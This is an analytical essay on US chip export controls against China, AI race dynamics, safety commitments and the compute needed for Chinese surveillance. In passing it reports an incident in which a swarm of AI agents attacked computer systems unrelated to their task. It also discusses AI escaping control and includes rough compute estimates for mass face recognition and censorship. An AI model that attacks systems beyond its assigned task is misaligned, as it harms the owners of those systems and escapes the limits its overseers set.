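Chhabra's figures for the gap look too high. He says the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as China's best, and that factories probably make a hundred times as many. Together, these figures imply a 400-fold gap in new compute, whereas Somala and Bye put Huawei's output at one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The estimates cover different years, and Chhabra compares the best chips rather than typical ones, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Even a 25-fold gap is enough to support the premise.

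Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons why chips will not remain a chokepoint. The first is that smugglers get chips past the controls. This is a fair criticism of enforcement, but it does little to show that compute is easy to replace. Chinese companies would not pay smugglers for Nvidia chips if they had equally good domestic ones.

The second reason is that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, although rivals with more chips can use them too, as with DeepSeek's published methods.

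The third is the most damaging. Chatham House points out that a country also gains from spreading AI quickly through its economy, which it can often do with small models that need no advanced chips. China could then get much of the benefit of AI without having the best model. The size of that benefit depends on whether small models are good enough for the work, because running large ones for hundreds of millions of people also takes a great deal of compute.

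Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but mainly objects to treating chips as a permanent chokepoint. Supporters of the controls can accept this objection, because they need the chokepoint to last only until the lead has served its purpose.

### How each government would use a lead

BIS gave a human-rights reason for the controls from the start. Its 2022 rule said that Chinese authorities were using AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights", and listed promoting human rights among the interests that could justify refusing a licence. Chhabra adds that Chinese security laws can compel companies to share data and to cooperate with the army and intelligence services. He also quotes John Garnaut, a former Australian government adviser, who argued in 2017 that Xi's project of ideological control "does not stop at China's borders".

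The evidence of China's repression at home is much stronger than the evidence of how it would use an AI lead abroad. For its conduct abroad, Chhabra relies mostly on party ideology and on China's exports of surveillance technology. These make coercion plausible, but they are weak evidence of how a country would behave with a kind of power that no country has yet had.

A more basic difficulty is that the premise is only about China. Someone could believe everything Chhabra says about Beijing and still doubt that an American lead would turn out well. He is careful to say that if the United States wins, it will have "the opportunity" to build democratic values into AI. In their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) accept that if the United States alone had superintelligence, other countries would be uneasy and would wonder whether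 Washington would lead responsibly or pursue narrower interests.

American officials have also praised export controls as a means of coercion. In his 2022 speech, Sullivan said controls had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in military equipment, and called them a possible "new strategic asset" to use against adversaries. Most people will see a difference between coercing an invader and coercing a peaceful neighbour. American courts, elections and newspapers also make abuses easier to expose and reverse, but these protections work best for Americans, because foreigners harmed by an American AI system cannot vote against the government that allowed it.

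### Dependence as danger and as leverage

A country that relies on a rival's chips can lose its supply, and relying on a rival's models raises other worries. Sullivan and Feldman fear that if much of the world adopted Chinese models, they could leak data and be used to monitor communications and run influence operations. Chhabra describes a Chinese strategy called "dual circulation", which aims to make China independent of foreign inputs while keeping other countries dependent on Chinese products. If he is right, Beijing accepts as fully as Washington does that depending on a rival is a security risk.

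So does Nvidia, but it draws the opposite conclusion. Programmers write AI software for a particular kind of chip, and moving it to another takes work, so developers who start with Nvidia tend to stay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that "we also need to be in China to win their developers" (Malay Mail, 2025). In May 2025, he had told reporters that Chinese researchers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips "will use their own" (Fortune, 2025). A year later, he said that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*.

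However, Washington can use this leverage only by cutting off the chips, and Chinese officials have known since it did so in October 2022 that it could happen again. They have good reason to build a domestic supply no matter how many Nvidia chips they can buy, and they have attached conditions to H200 imports to protect that effort. Chhabra thinks sales would give Chinese firms time to fill the gaps in their own technology, as he believes happened with 5G. Selling chips might have kept China dependent before 2022, but now it would probably take some customers from Huawei without changing Beijing's plans.

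Huang has since made a more modest case in public. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that Americans should get the best chips first. He did not ask for permission to sell them to China.

He has also opposed a ban on Chinese open models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in July. Depending on a downloaded model is less risky in one respect, because its developer cannot take it back. Users may still rely on the developer for the next version, and they may not notice a flaw or bias in the one they have.

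The premise that dependence is dangerous also applies to America's friends. Chatham House advises middle powers to be careful about relying on an AI supply chain they do not control, because American policy has become unpredictable. A French or Indian official who takes that danger seriously has a reason to buy less from both the United States and China.

China's leverage comes from minerals. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 Beijing began to require export licences for seven of them, including two critical for the magnets in missiles and electric vehicles. In October 2025 it added five more and extended its controls to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, a counterpart to the American foreign direct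 product rule.

Beijing paused the October measures for a year after Xi and President Trump met, and on 9 November 2026 extended the pause to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Global Rift notes that the April licences remain in force. Washington suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies in the same month that the Chinese pause began, and both suspensions end on the same day. The matching dates strongly suggest that China won a concession on American export controls through its mineral controls.

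The arrangement survived the remote-access rule, at least at first. On 17 November China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). About a week later the ministry extended a separate pause on mineral export restrictions against the United States until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Both deadlines are short, so Beijing could change its mind quickly.

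Rare earths are probably the best evidence that dependence is dangerous. They also show why cutting China off from chips may not make the United States safer right away, because Beijing can retaliate before American manufacturers have other suppliers. The cautious course would be to open new mines and refineries before separating the industries. But that would take years, and many supporters of strict controls think the decisive period for AI will come sooner.

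### How soon self-improving AI arrives

Sullivan and Feldman argue that most disputes about AI strategy come down to three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, meaning systems that far outpace humans and can improve themselves? Are breakthroughs hard to copy? And is China racing to build the best models, or does it plan to imitate them? Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds. In the four where China is racing, they see these roles for export controls:

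| Is superintelligence reachable? | Is catching up hard? | Role of export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tighten them as far as anyone can enforce them |
| Yes | No | Buy some time, or achieve almost nothing if China has its own chips and software |
| No | Yes | Slow China down, without getting in the way of American AI abroad |
| No | No | Offer less benefit, and in extreme cases do harm |

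Self-improvement matters because it could turn a short lead into a long one. Suppose AI takes over AI research and makes it five times as fast. A country that reached this point six months before its rival would make two and a half years' worth of progress, at the old rate, before the rival's research sped up too. Without self-improvement, the rival would get each new capability six months late.

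*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* goes further and predicts that, once AI automates most of the main bottlenecks in research, the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes decisive. This prediction is too strong if the rival can steal the leader's model or train on its outputs. A self-improving system would also need chips for its experiments, so a country short of compute might speed up less even after catching up in software.

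The drawbacks of strict controls also tend to come later than the benefits. In Rhodium's scenarios, the extra lead from strict enforcement may be gone by 2030. That lead could be decisive if self-improving AI arrives before then. But if self-improving AI takes until 2040, the United States may have used up its leverage and helped to create a Chinese chip industry, and the lead will have disappeared long before it was needed.

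Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) uses this reasoning to defend the H200 decision. It argues that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall", so strict controls would shut American companies out of the largest chip market for little gain.

AI progress has plainly not stalled, contrary to the claim about a wall. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index and beat the earlier trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. People still direct this research, so AI is not yet improving itself unaided.

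The Brookings argument also has a logical gap. In Sullivan and Feldman's scheme, controls are still valuable without superintelligence as long as catching up is hard, so the case for loosening them depends on Brookings's other claim, that Chinese developers can already keep up. It cites GLM-5, a Z.AI model that codes about as well as American tools and, according to Brookings, relies entirely on Chinese chips. The result is impressive, but one good model does not show that China can make enough chips for all its developers.

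The same gap can weaken the case for strict controls. If superintelligence is both close and easy to copy, a large lead in chips might give a lead of only a few months in superintelligence. In its press release, BIS now presents its remote-access rule as protection for "super intelligence" chips, but the new name is not evidence of how long such a lead would last.

A short timeline would also make the contest more dangerous. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will attack a rival's data centres, first with cyberattacks and perhaps with missiles, to stop it from building superintelligence alone. If they are right, the belief in a short timeline that makes Washington want the largest possible lead would also give Beijing its strongest reason to sabotage that lead.

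### From military denial to broad separation

Hardly anyone in American politics disputes the narrowest conclusion. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren says that she has not met a single American, Democrat or Republican, who would let the Chinese military use American AI against the United States. A government has enough reason to refuse chips to a weapons laboratory if it believes the chips are useful for weapons, whether or not a lead in AI is decisive and whenever superintelligence arrives.

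The case for restricting advanced chips for a whole country also assumes that sellers cannot tell military buyers from civilian ones, as BIS argued in 2022. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government tries to remove the barriers between commercial technology and the armed forces, so an exporter often cannot know where a chip will end up. This argument is convincing for large clusters of powerful chips, because the same data centre can serve a retailer and a navy, but much less convincing for a student's laptop or a published paper.

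Seeking the largest possible lead also requires that the advantage be decisive, hard to copy and close enough in time to justify the downsides. This aim has no obvious stopping point, since almost anything that helps Chinese AI shrinks the lead. Sullivan tried to set a limit in October 2024, when he described the administration's approach as "de-risking, not decoupling", with a high fence around a small yard of sensitive technologies (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). But the yard is hard to keep small when the technology inside it is useful for nearly everything. Chhabra's proposals already include keeping Chinese tools out of American chip factories and restricting access to frontier models for every company headquartered in China.

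Advocates of such a broad separation have to show that each broken link will hurt China more than the United States, that other countries will join the American side instead of building their own systems or buying from China, and that the United States can bear the retaliation. Anyone judging the policy by rights and safety also needs to know whether American developers would use a longer lead to make their systems safer. The four premises do not establish any of this, and the exchange of suspended rules suggests that China's mineral controls have already hurt the United States enough to change its policy.

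## Whether a longer lead is spent on safety

A longer American lead makes AI safer only if American developers use the extra time for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued since early 2025 that they could. So far, the evidence for this is limited. By December 2026, Anthropic had delayed its next model by about six weeks. Competition with other American companies is a better explanation than competition with China for why it did not wait longer.

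### How a lead could buy time

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, American developers could spend six months making their systems safe and still be first. If the countries were level, neither could spare the six months, because each would fear being dominated by the other. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time for safety work, so Amodei prefers to rely on export controls as far as possible. He called this his best guess and said that "it may be futile".

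Amodei also thought a comfortable lead would remove the best objection to American AI safety bills. Opponents had said that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and he agreed with them.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies start to slow down. AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

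His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down only by as much time as they lead Chinese projects. In his essay, he therefore also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described the third step as seeking coordination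 with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and praised a new US-China hotline for AI incidents.

Those two aims may conflict. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. But a threat gives Beijing a reason to agree only if Washington will hold back in return. Controls that stay in place whatever China does can still gain time, but they are of little use in negotiations.

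The lead is also shorter than the two years in Amodei's example. Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones, and Ahmed's November 2026 report gave nine months as the upper end. If developers spent a quarter of a nine-month lead on safety, the share Amodei suggested, they would have about ten weeks.

Many safety measures require little or no lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the testing and disclosure rules in recent American bills add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that likely follow-up rules might add another 1%. Together, these would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. If the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year, that shortens the United States' lead by about five days. A lead matters much more for a deliberate slowdown, which would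 use up weeks or months of it.

### A model of the trade between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how teams racing to build AI trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

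A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the follower can expect s(1 − e). The follower could instead win by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what that victory would be worth to it. It will do so if

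s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e. The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, or zero if Δ is at least e.

When Δ = 0.30 and e = 0.60, the leader chooses s = 0.50, so the risk is 50%. If the leader chose 0.70 instead, the follower could win with safety just under 0.40. That is better for the follower than the 0.28 it can expect from letting the leader win, so it would lower its safety level and win.

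Now suppose export controls widen the gap by 40%, to 0.42. This is about how much Rhodium's strict enforcement scenario would lengthen the Chinese lag in 2027, from 16 months to 22. The result depends on what happens to enmity:

| Case | Gap (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (Δ/e) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new controls | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Controls, same enmity | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 30% |
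| Controls, enmity up 40% | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Controls, enmity at its maximum | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 58% |

Controls reduce the risk only if they increase the gap (Δ) by a larger percentage than they increase enmity (e). This holds for any starting values where Δ is below e. The starting values used here are invented, and nobody knows how to convert months of lead into units of Δ.

Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but the inequality above uses only the follower's. In the race between the two countries, how much Beijing would mind an American victory therefore matters more than how Americans feel about China, except as far as American feelings influence Chinese ones.

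In the model, extra teams can also increase the danger, which grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A follower that can see exactly how far behind it is knows how much safety it must sacrifice to win. The model leaves out the opposite danger, that a government unable to see its rival's progress will overestimate that progress and rush.

The model is deliberately simple, with one winner and one all-or-nothing disaster. These assumptions fit a sudden takeoff in self-improving AI better than years of gradual progress in which several countries have powerful systems.

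### The closest rival is another American company

The formula uses the gap between the leader and its nearest rival, both of which were American in 2026. Amodei wrote in November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

A close American rival can eliminate the benefit of the controls. Suppose an American follower is only 0.05 behind the leader and has an enmity of 0.30, half that of the Chinese team. That follower limits the leader to a safety level of 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17, so controls that push the Chinese team from 0.30 behind to 0.42 behind would not change the result.

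Amodei's answer to this, which he gave to ChinaTalk, is that Congress can bring all the American companies under the same law, whereas nobody has authority over both the United States and China. If such a law stopped American companies from undercutting each other on safety, the gap that mattered would be the one between American and Chinese companies, and widening it would help. The safety benefit of export controls therefore depends heavily on domestic regulation, and a government that tightens the controls while blocking regulation gets little of that benefit.

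The Chinese response to the September essay was hostile. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the state-backed Global Times calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, who has been frank about China's shortage of lithography machines, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

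State media had political reasons to attack the essay, but a personal blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, which went viral the same week, is harder to dismiss. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu as saying that he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone, and that he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. Liu also writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same models if he slacked off.

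These reactions make it likely that the controls, and the arguments for them, have increased Chinese hostility, but the reactions don't show by how much. Liu's main fear is that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves, and he might fear that even if there were no export controls.

A follower can also turn to sabotage, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict, or to war. Bauschard warns that a very large American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Beijing might move against Taiwan before the lead became permanent. The model does not include such attacks, so it probably understates the danger of a wide gap combined with high enmity.

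### The stag hunt and mutual deregulation

Some critics think the United States and China are not in a race. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, compare them to two hunters in a story by Rousseau, who can catch a stag only if they work together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, and they will hunt it if each expects the other to cooperate, but they will settle for rabbits if each expects the other to leave.

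Suppose two countries can each be careful or race. If both are careful, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the careful one gets 0. A country that thinks the other will be careful with probability p expects 4p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Being careful is the better choice if p is more than two-thirds, so each country's choice depends on how much it trusts the other to be careful.

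If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the other country does, even if that country can be trusted to be careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to how Amodei described the US-China race in 2025. So the disagreement is largely about whether a country would rather win alone or be careful together with its rival.

Babic and Wong point out that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, for example. This argument is good for commerce but weaker for military power, where one country's advantage is the other's disadvantage. It is strongest for accidents, since neither government gains from an AI system that escapes control. Amodei partly agrees, and told ChinaTalk that truly compelling evidence of danger to every country might change how the two governments behave. Such evidence would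 make winning alone less attractive and turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does too.

If export controls cut China's reward for racing alone from 3 to 2.5, China needs to be only 57% confident that the United States will be careful before being careful too. But if the same controls raise the American reward from 3 to 3.5, the United States needs to be 80% confident that China will be careful. A larger lead makes it easier for the leader to be cautious, but it also makes racing more tempting.

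In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises governments that give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this "Regulation Sacrifice" rests on three false promises: that a lead will last, that deregulation speeds up innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country more secure. In his view, if both countries make the sacrifice, both become more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that nobody can control.

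Amodei wants more regulation, so he is not Abiri's main target. But Abiri's first criticism still applies to him, because a country cannot use a lead for safety once the lead has disappeared. Abiri's evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That comparison ended in early 2025, and a small difference in scores can hide a larger difference in the ability to do long, difficult tasks. Chinese models were still months behind in late 2026, but only because American developers kept improving theirs, and such a lead shrinks as soon as they stop.

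### What American developers did with their lead

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded what its safety procedures could handle. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that the company now promises a delay only if its leaders believe both that Anthropic leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new policy reflects the argument that a lead gives a developer time to work on safety. But export controls can satisfy only part of the first condition, because Anthropic would have to lead OpenAI and Google as well as China.

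OpenAI had earlier said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to remain more protective than that developer.

Anthropic moved partly in the other direction on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced two measures. Under the first, a speed limit on self-improvement, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei's essay proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) sees the difference as a sign of the pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors.

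In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that even if it took six more generations for AI to get beyond human control, Anthropic's waits would add only 84 days. The real delay may well be shorter, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

The second measure was a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic. The company postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. He said Anthropic would wait longer if the work was not finished.

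A delay by one company barely reduces the national lead over China. While Anthropic waits, OpenAI and Google carry on, so the United States can lose at most Anthropic's lead over the next American developer. Six weeks is about 15% of a nine-month lead over China, not absurdly far below the quarter Amodei had imagined, but competition with China is still a poor reason for Anthropic to choose 14 days instead of 60. Häggström's explanation is that Amodei will not accept the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same, and this fits the facts better.

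The Straits Times reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the September essay, but their endorsements did not commit them to anything. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that month. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

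Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it did not make him delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. Karpf also expects the company to revise its voluntary proposals whenever they interfere with its plans. That expectation is reasonable, since in February Anthropic revised a promise that it found too burdensome to keep alone.

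Anthropic's advice to governments contains a similar tension. In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic urges policymakers to tighten chip controls and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies, and warns that the chance to "lock in that lead" may not last. But each month that developers spend on safety shortens the lead by a month, so a government that wants to keep the whole lead will object to any such delay.

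### What Chinese developers published while short of chips

If a lead gives developers time for safety, a shortage of chips might be expected to take that time away. Chinese developers felt the shortage, and a CSIS piece on China's challenge to American AI leadership quotes people at two of them. Wang Qi, of Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources the most severe problem in May 2025. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money was not a problem for his company but the ban on advanced chips was.

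Chinese companies nevertheless made more safety commitments in this period. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed pledges drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses before release. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds the pledges broadly similar to the commitments that Western companies made in Seoul in May 2024.

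DeepSeek's R1 shows that a pledge does not necessarily become routine practice. The company released the model in January 2025, a month after the pledges, with a technical report that contained very little about safety. In September, Nature published a peer-reviewed version with a much fuller evaluation. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with the filtering system that the company runs on its own service. Anyone who had downloaded the weights before then had the model without the filter.

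The most detailed Chinese framework came from outside the main commercial developers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. When the laboratory tested recent Chinese and American models against it, none crossed a red line, but most reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Companies that did not write the framework have no obligation to delay a model because of it.

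A shortage of chips does not justify skipping dangerous-capability tests. Astral Codex Ten guesses that a large developer could run them for about $25 million, or a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. For a Chinese company with a tenth of that budget, the same tests would take 1% of it. Chip scarcity is more likely to reduce safety by adding to the pressure to release early, or by leaving too little compute for alignment experiments on large models.

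### Separating the controls from everything else

Neither record shows what effect the export controls had. American developers have led China since before October 2022, and in that time their safety policies became stricter in some years and looser in others. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the month after Washington relaxed the H200 rules. The timing fits the idea that a smaller expected lead leaves less room for caution, but the company's stated reason applies just as well to its American competitors.

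Anthropic's six-week delay coincided with the remote-access rule, but it also came after the Hugging Face incident, Coxon's resignation and months of public alarm. Amodei says the delay was proactive. Even if he had cited the longer lead as a reason, nobody could say whether Anthropic would have waited without it.

The Chinese evidence has the same problem. Chinese companies signed their pledges after Western companies had signed similar ones, and they must also follow their government's own rules for AI services. DeepSeek's fuller safety evaluation appeared after peer review, which is unrelated to chips. Published documents are also an imperfect measure of conduct, because a company can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a framework and ignore it.

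The remote-access rule may provide a better test once its grace period ends in February 2027, because some Chinese developers depend on rented chips much more than others. If the most dependent developers start to spend less time evaluating their models before release while the rest do not, chip scarcity is probably harming safety. The equivalent test in the United States is whether any developer adopts the 60-to-90-day wait once Chinese developers have fallen further behind. Both tests require companies to disclose how long they evaluate each model and how much compute they use for safety, but few do so in a form that outsiders can compare.

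## Surveillance and censorship inside China

Export controls have reduced American companies' role in Chinese surveillance, but there is little sign that they have reduced the surveillance itself. Face recognition and ordinary censorship need few chips, and Chinese companies could already make many of the tools before the United States restricted their suppliers. Newer systems that interpret text and video need far more compute, so chip controls are more likely to limit them.

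### Controls with a human rights purpose

In October 2019 the United States put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China where the authorities had sent around a million people, mostly Uyghurs and other Muslims, to camps and prisons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covers the region's Public Security Bureau, 18 local police bureaus and a police college. The other eight are companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the voice-recognition developer iFlytek.

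BIS acted on foreign policy grounds because it considered all 28 organisations to be implicated in repression, arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance. The licence requirement covered every item under US jurisdiction, and BIS would presume that licence applications for nearly all of these items should be denied. The exceptions included medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents. A committee of several government departments can add an organisation to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so listings tend to last.

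The October 2022 chip rule restricts a few powerful products for the whole country, whereas a listing restricts nearly every American product for a few buyers. BIS's reasons for the rule included AI surveillance as well as military uses, and CNAS's *New US Export Controls Need Allied Support* (2022) argues that human rights "were not an afterthought". It describes how advanced chips help China combine phone tracking, biometric data and travel records to follow minorities and dissidents. This rationale holds only if surveillance needs the kind of chips the rule restricts.

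### How much compute surveillance needs

A face-recognition system finds a face in a picture, uses a neural network to turn it into a list of perhaps 512 numbers, and searches a database for the most similar list. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes police contracts for such systems, including one from August 2018 in which a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. A rough calculation gives the number of chips such a system needs.

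Suppose that turning a face into numbers takes 25 billion operations, and that an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a fifth of its rated 8-bit speed. One chip could then process a photograph of everyone in the database in about half an hour:

30 million × 25 billion ÷ 400 trillion ≈ 1,900 seconds

Comparing two lists of 512 numbers takes about 1,000 operations, so searching the whole database takes about 31 billion. This brings the total for each new sighting to 56 billion. If cameras catch every person 50 times a day, the 1.5 billion daily sightings require 8.4 × 10^19 operations. An H100 can do about 3.5 × 10^19 in a day, so three would be enough.

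The table extends the calculation to other tasks for the same 30 million people. It assumes one camera for every two people. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, attributes this national ratio to analysts.

| Task | Assumptions | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise faces | 50 sightings per person per day | 3 |
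| Find the faces in live video | 5 frames a second, 10 billion operations per frame | 1,900, or a cheap chip in each camera |
| Filter messages with a small classifier | 50 messages of 20 tokens per person per day, 100 million parameters | Less than 1 |
| Filter the same messages with a large language model | 35 billion parameters in use | 60 |
| Interpret video with a model that handles images and text | One frame per camera every 10 seconds, 500 tokens per frame, 7 billion parameters | 26,000 |
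| For comparison: train a frontier model in 100 days | 10^26 operations | 29,000 |

The assumptions are only plausible round numbers, but even if the estimate is ten times too low, face recognition would need 30 chips, far below the remote-access rule's threshold of about 760 H100s. Police could also do the work with about 17 H20s or with Chinese chips. Controls aimed at frontier training are unlikely to stop this kind of surveillance.

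China has enough chips to censor messages with large language models, which can often follow the puns, irony and coded references that small classifiers miss. A language model needs 350 times as much compute as a small classifier in this example, but screening the whole country's messages would still take only about 3,000 H100s, far fewer than China has.

A model that interprets video could report that people are gathering or unrolling a banner, even if nobody has programmed it to look for banners. Running one on every camera in China would take about 1.2 million H100s, more than the million or so that Chinese companies were reportedly renting abroad in 2026. Chip controls could prevent that for years. But police could use far fewer chips by running the large model only when a simpler program detects something unusual. If they sent it 1% of the frames, covering the 30 million people in the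 table would take about 260 chips.

### What police gain from AI

Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman provide the best evidence that AI makes repression more effective. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, and nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts with 7,837 face recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts for policing and public security.

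Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, AI purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as a growing local economy, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues also made an estimate using only the unrest they could predict from the weather. This estimate was higher, between 0.35 and 0.38, but the method includes a random step, and the median estimate over 100 repetitions was 0.24, which is probably a better guide.

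Measuring whether the AI worked is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The study gets around this by comparing how places with different amounts of police AI respond to weather that favours unrest. In a prefecture with an average amount, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the effect was

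0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69

The additional AI reduced the effect by a quarter. AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not reduce it, so the result is less likely to be due only to richer or better-run local governments.

The reduction of a quarter is statistically weak in the simplest version of the analysis, though stronger once the study accounts for population. The study measures unrest that reached the news, which is only one sign of repression. But the result is plausible, and it means taking AI away from the police could leave people freer to protest. The procurement data end in 2019, so the study cannot show whether export controls have had that effect.

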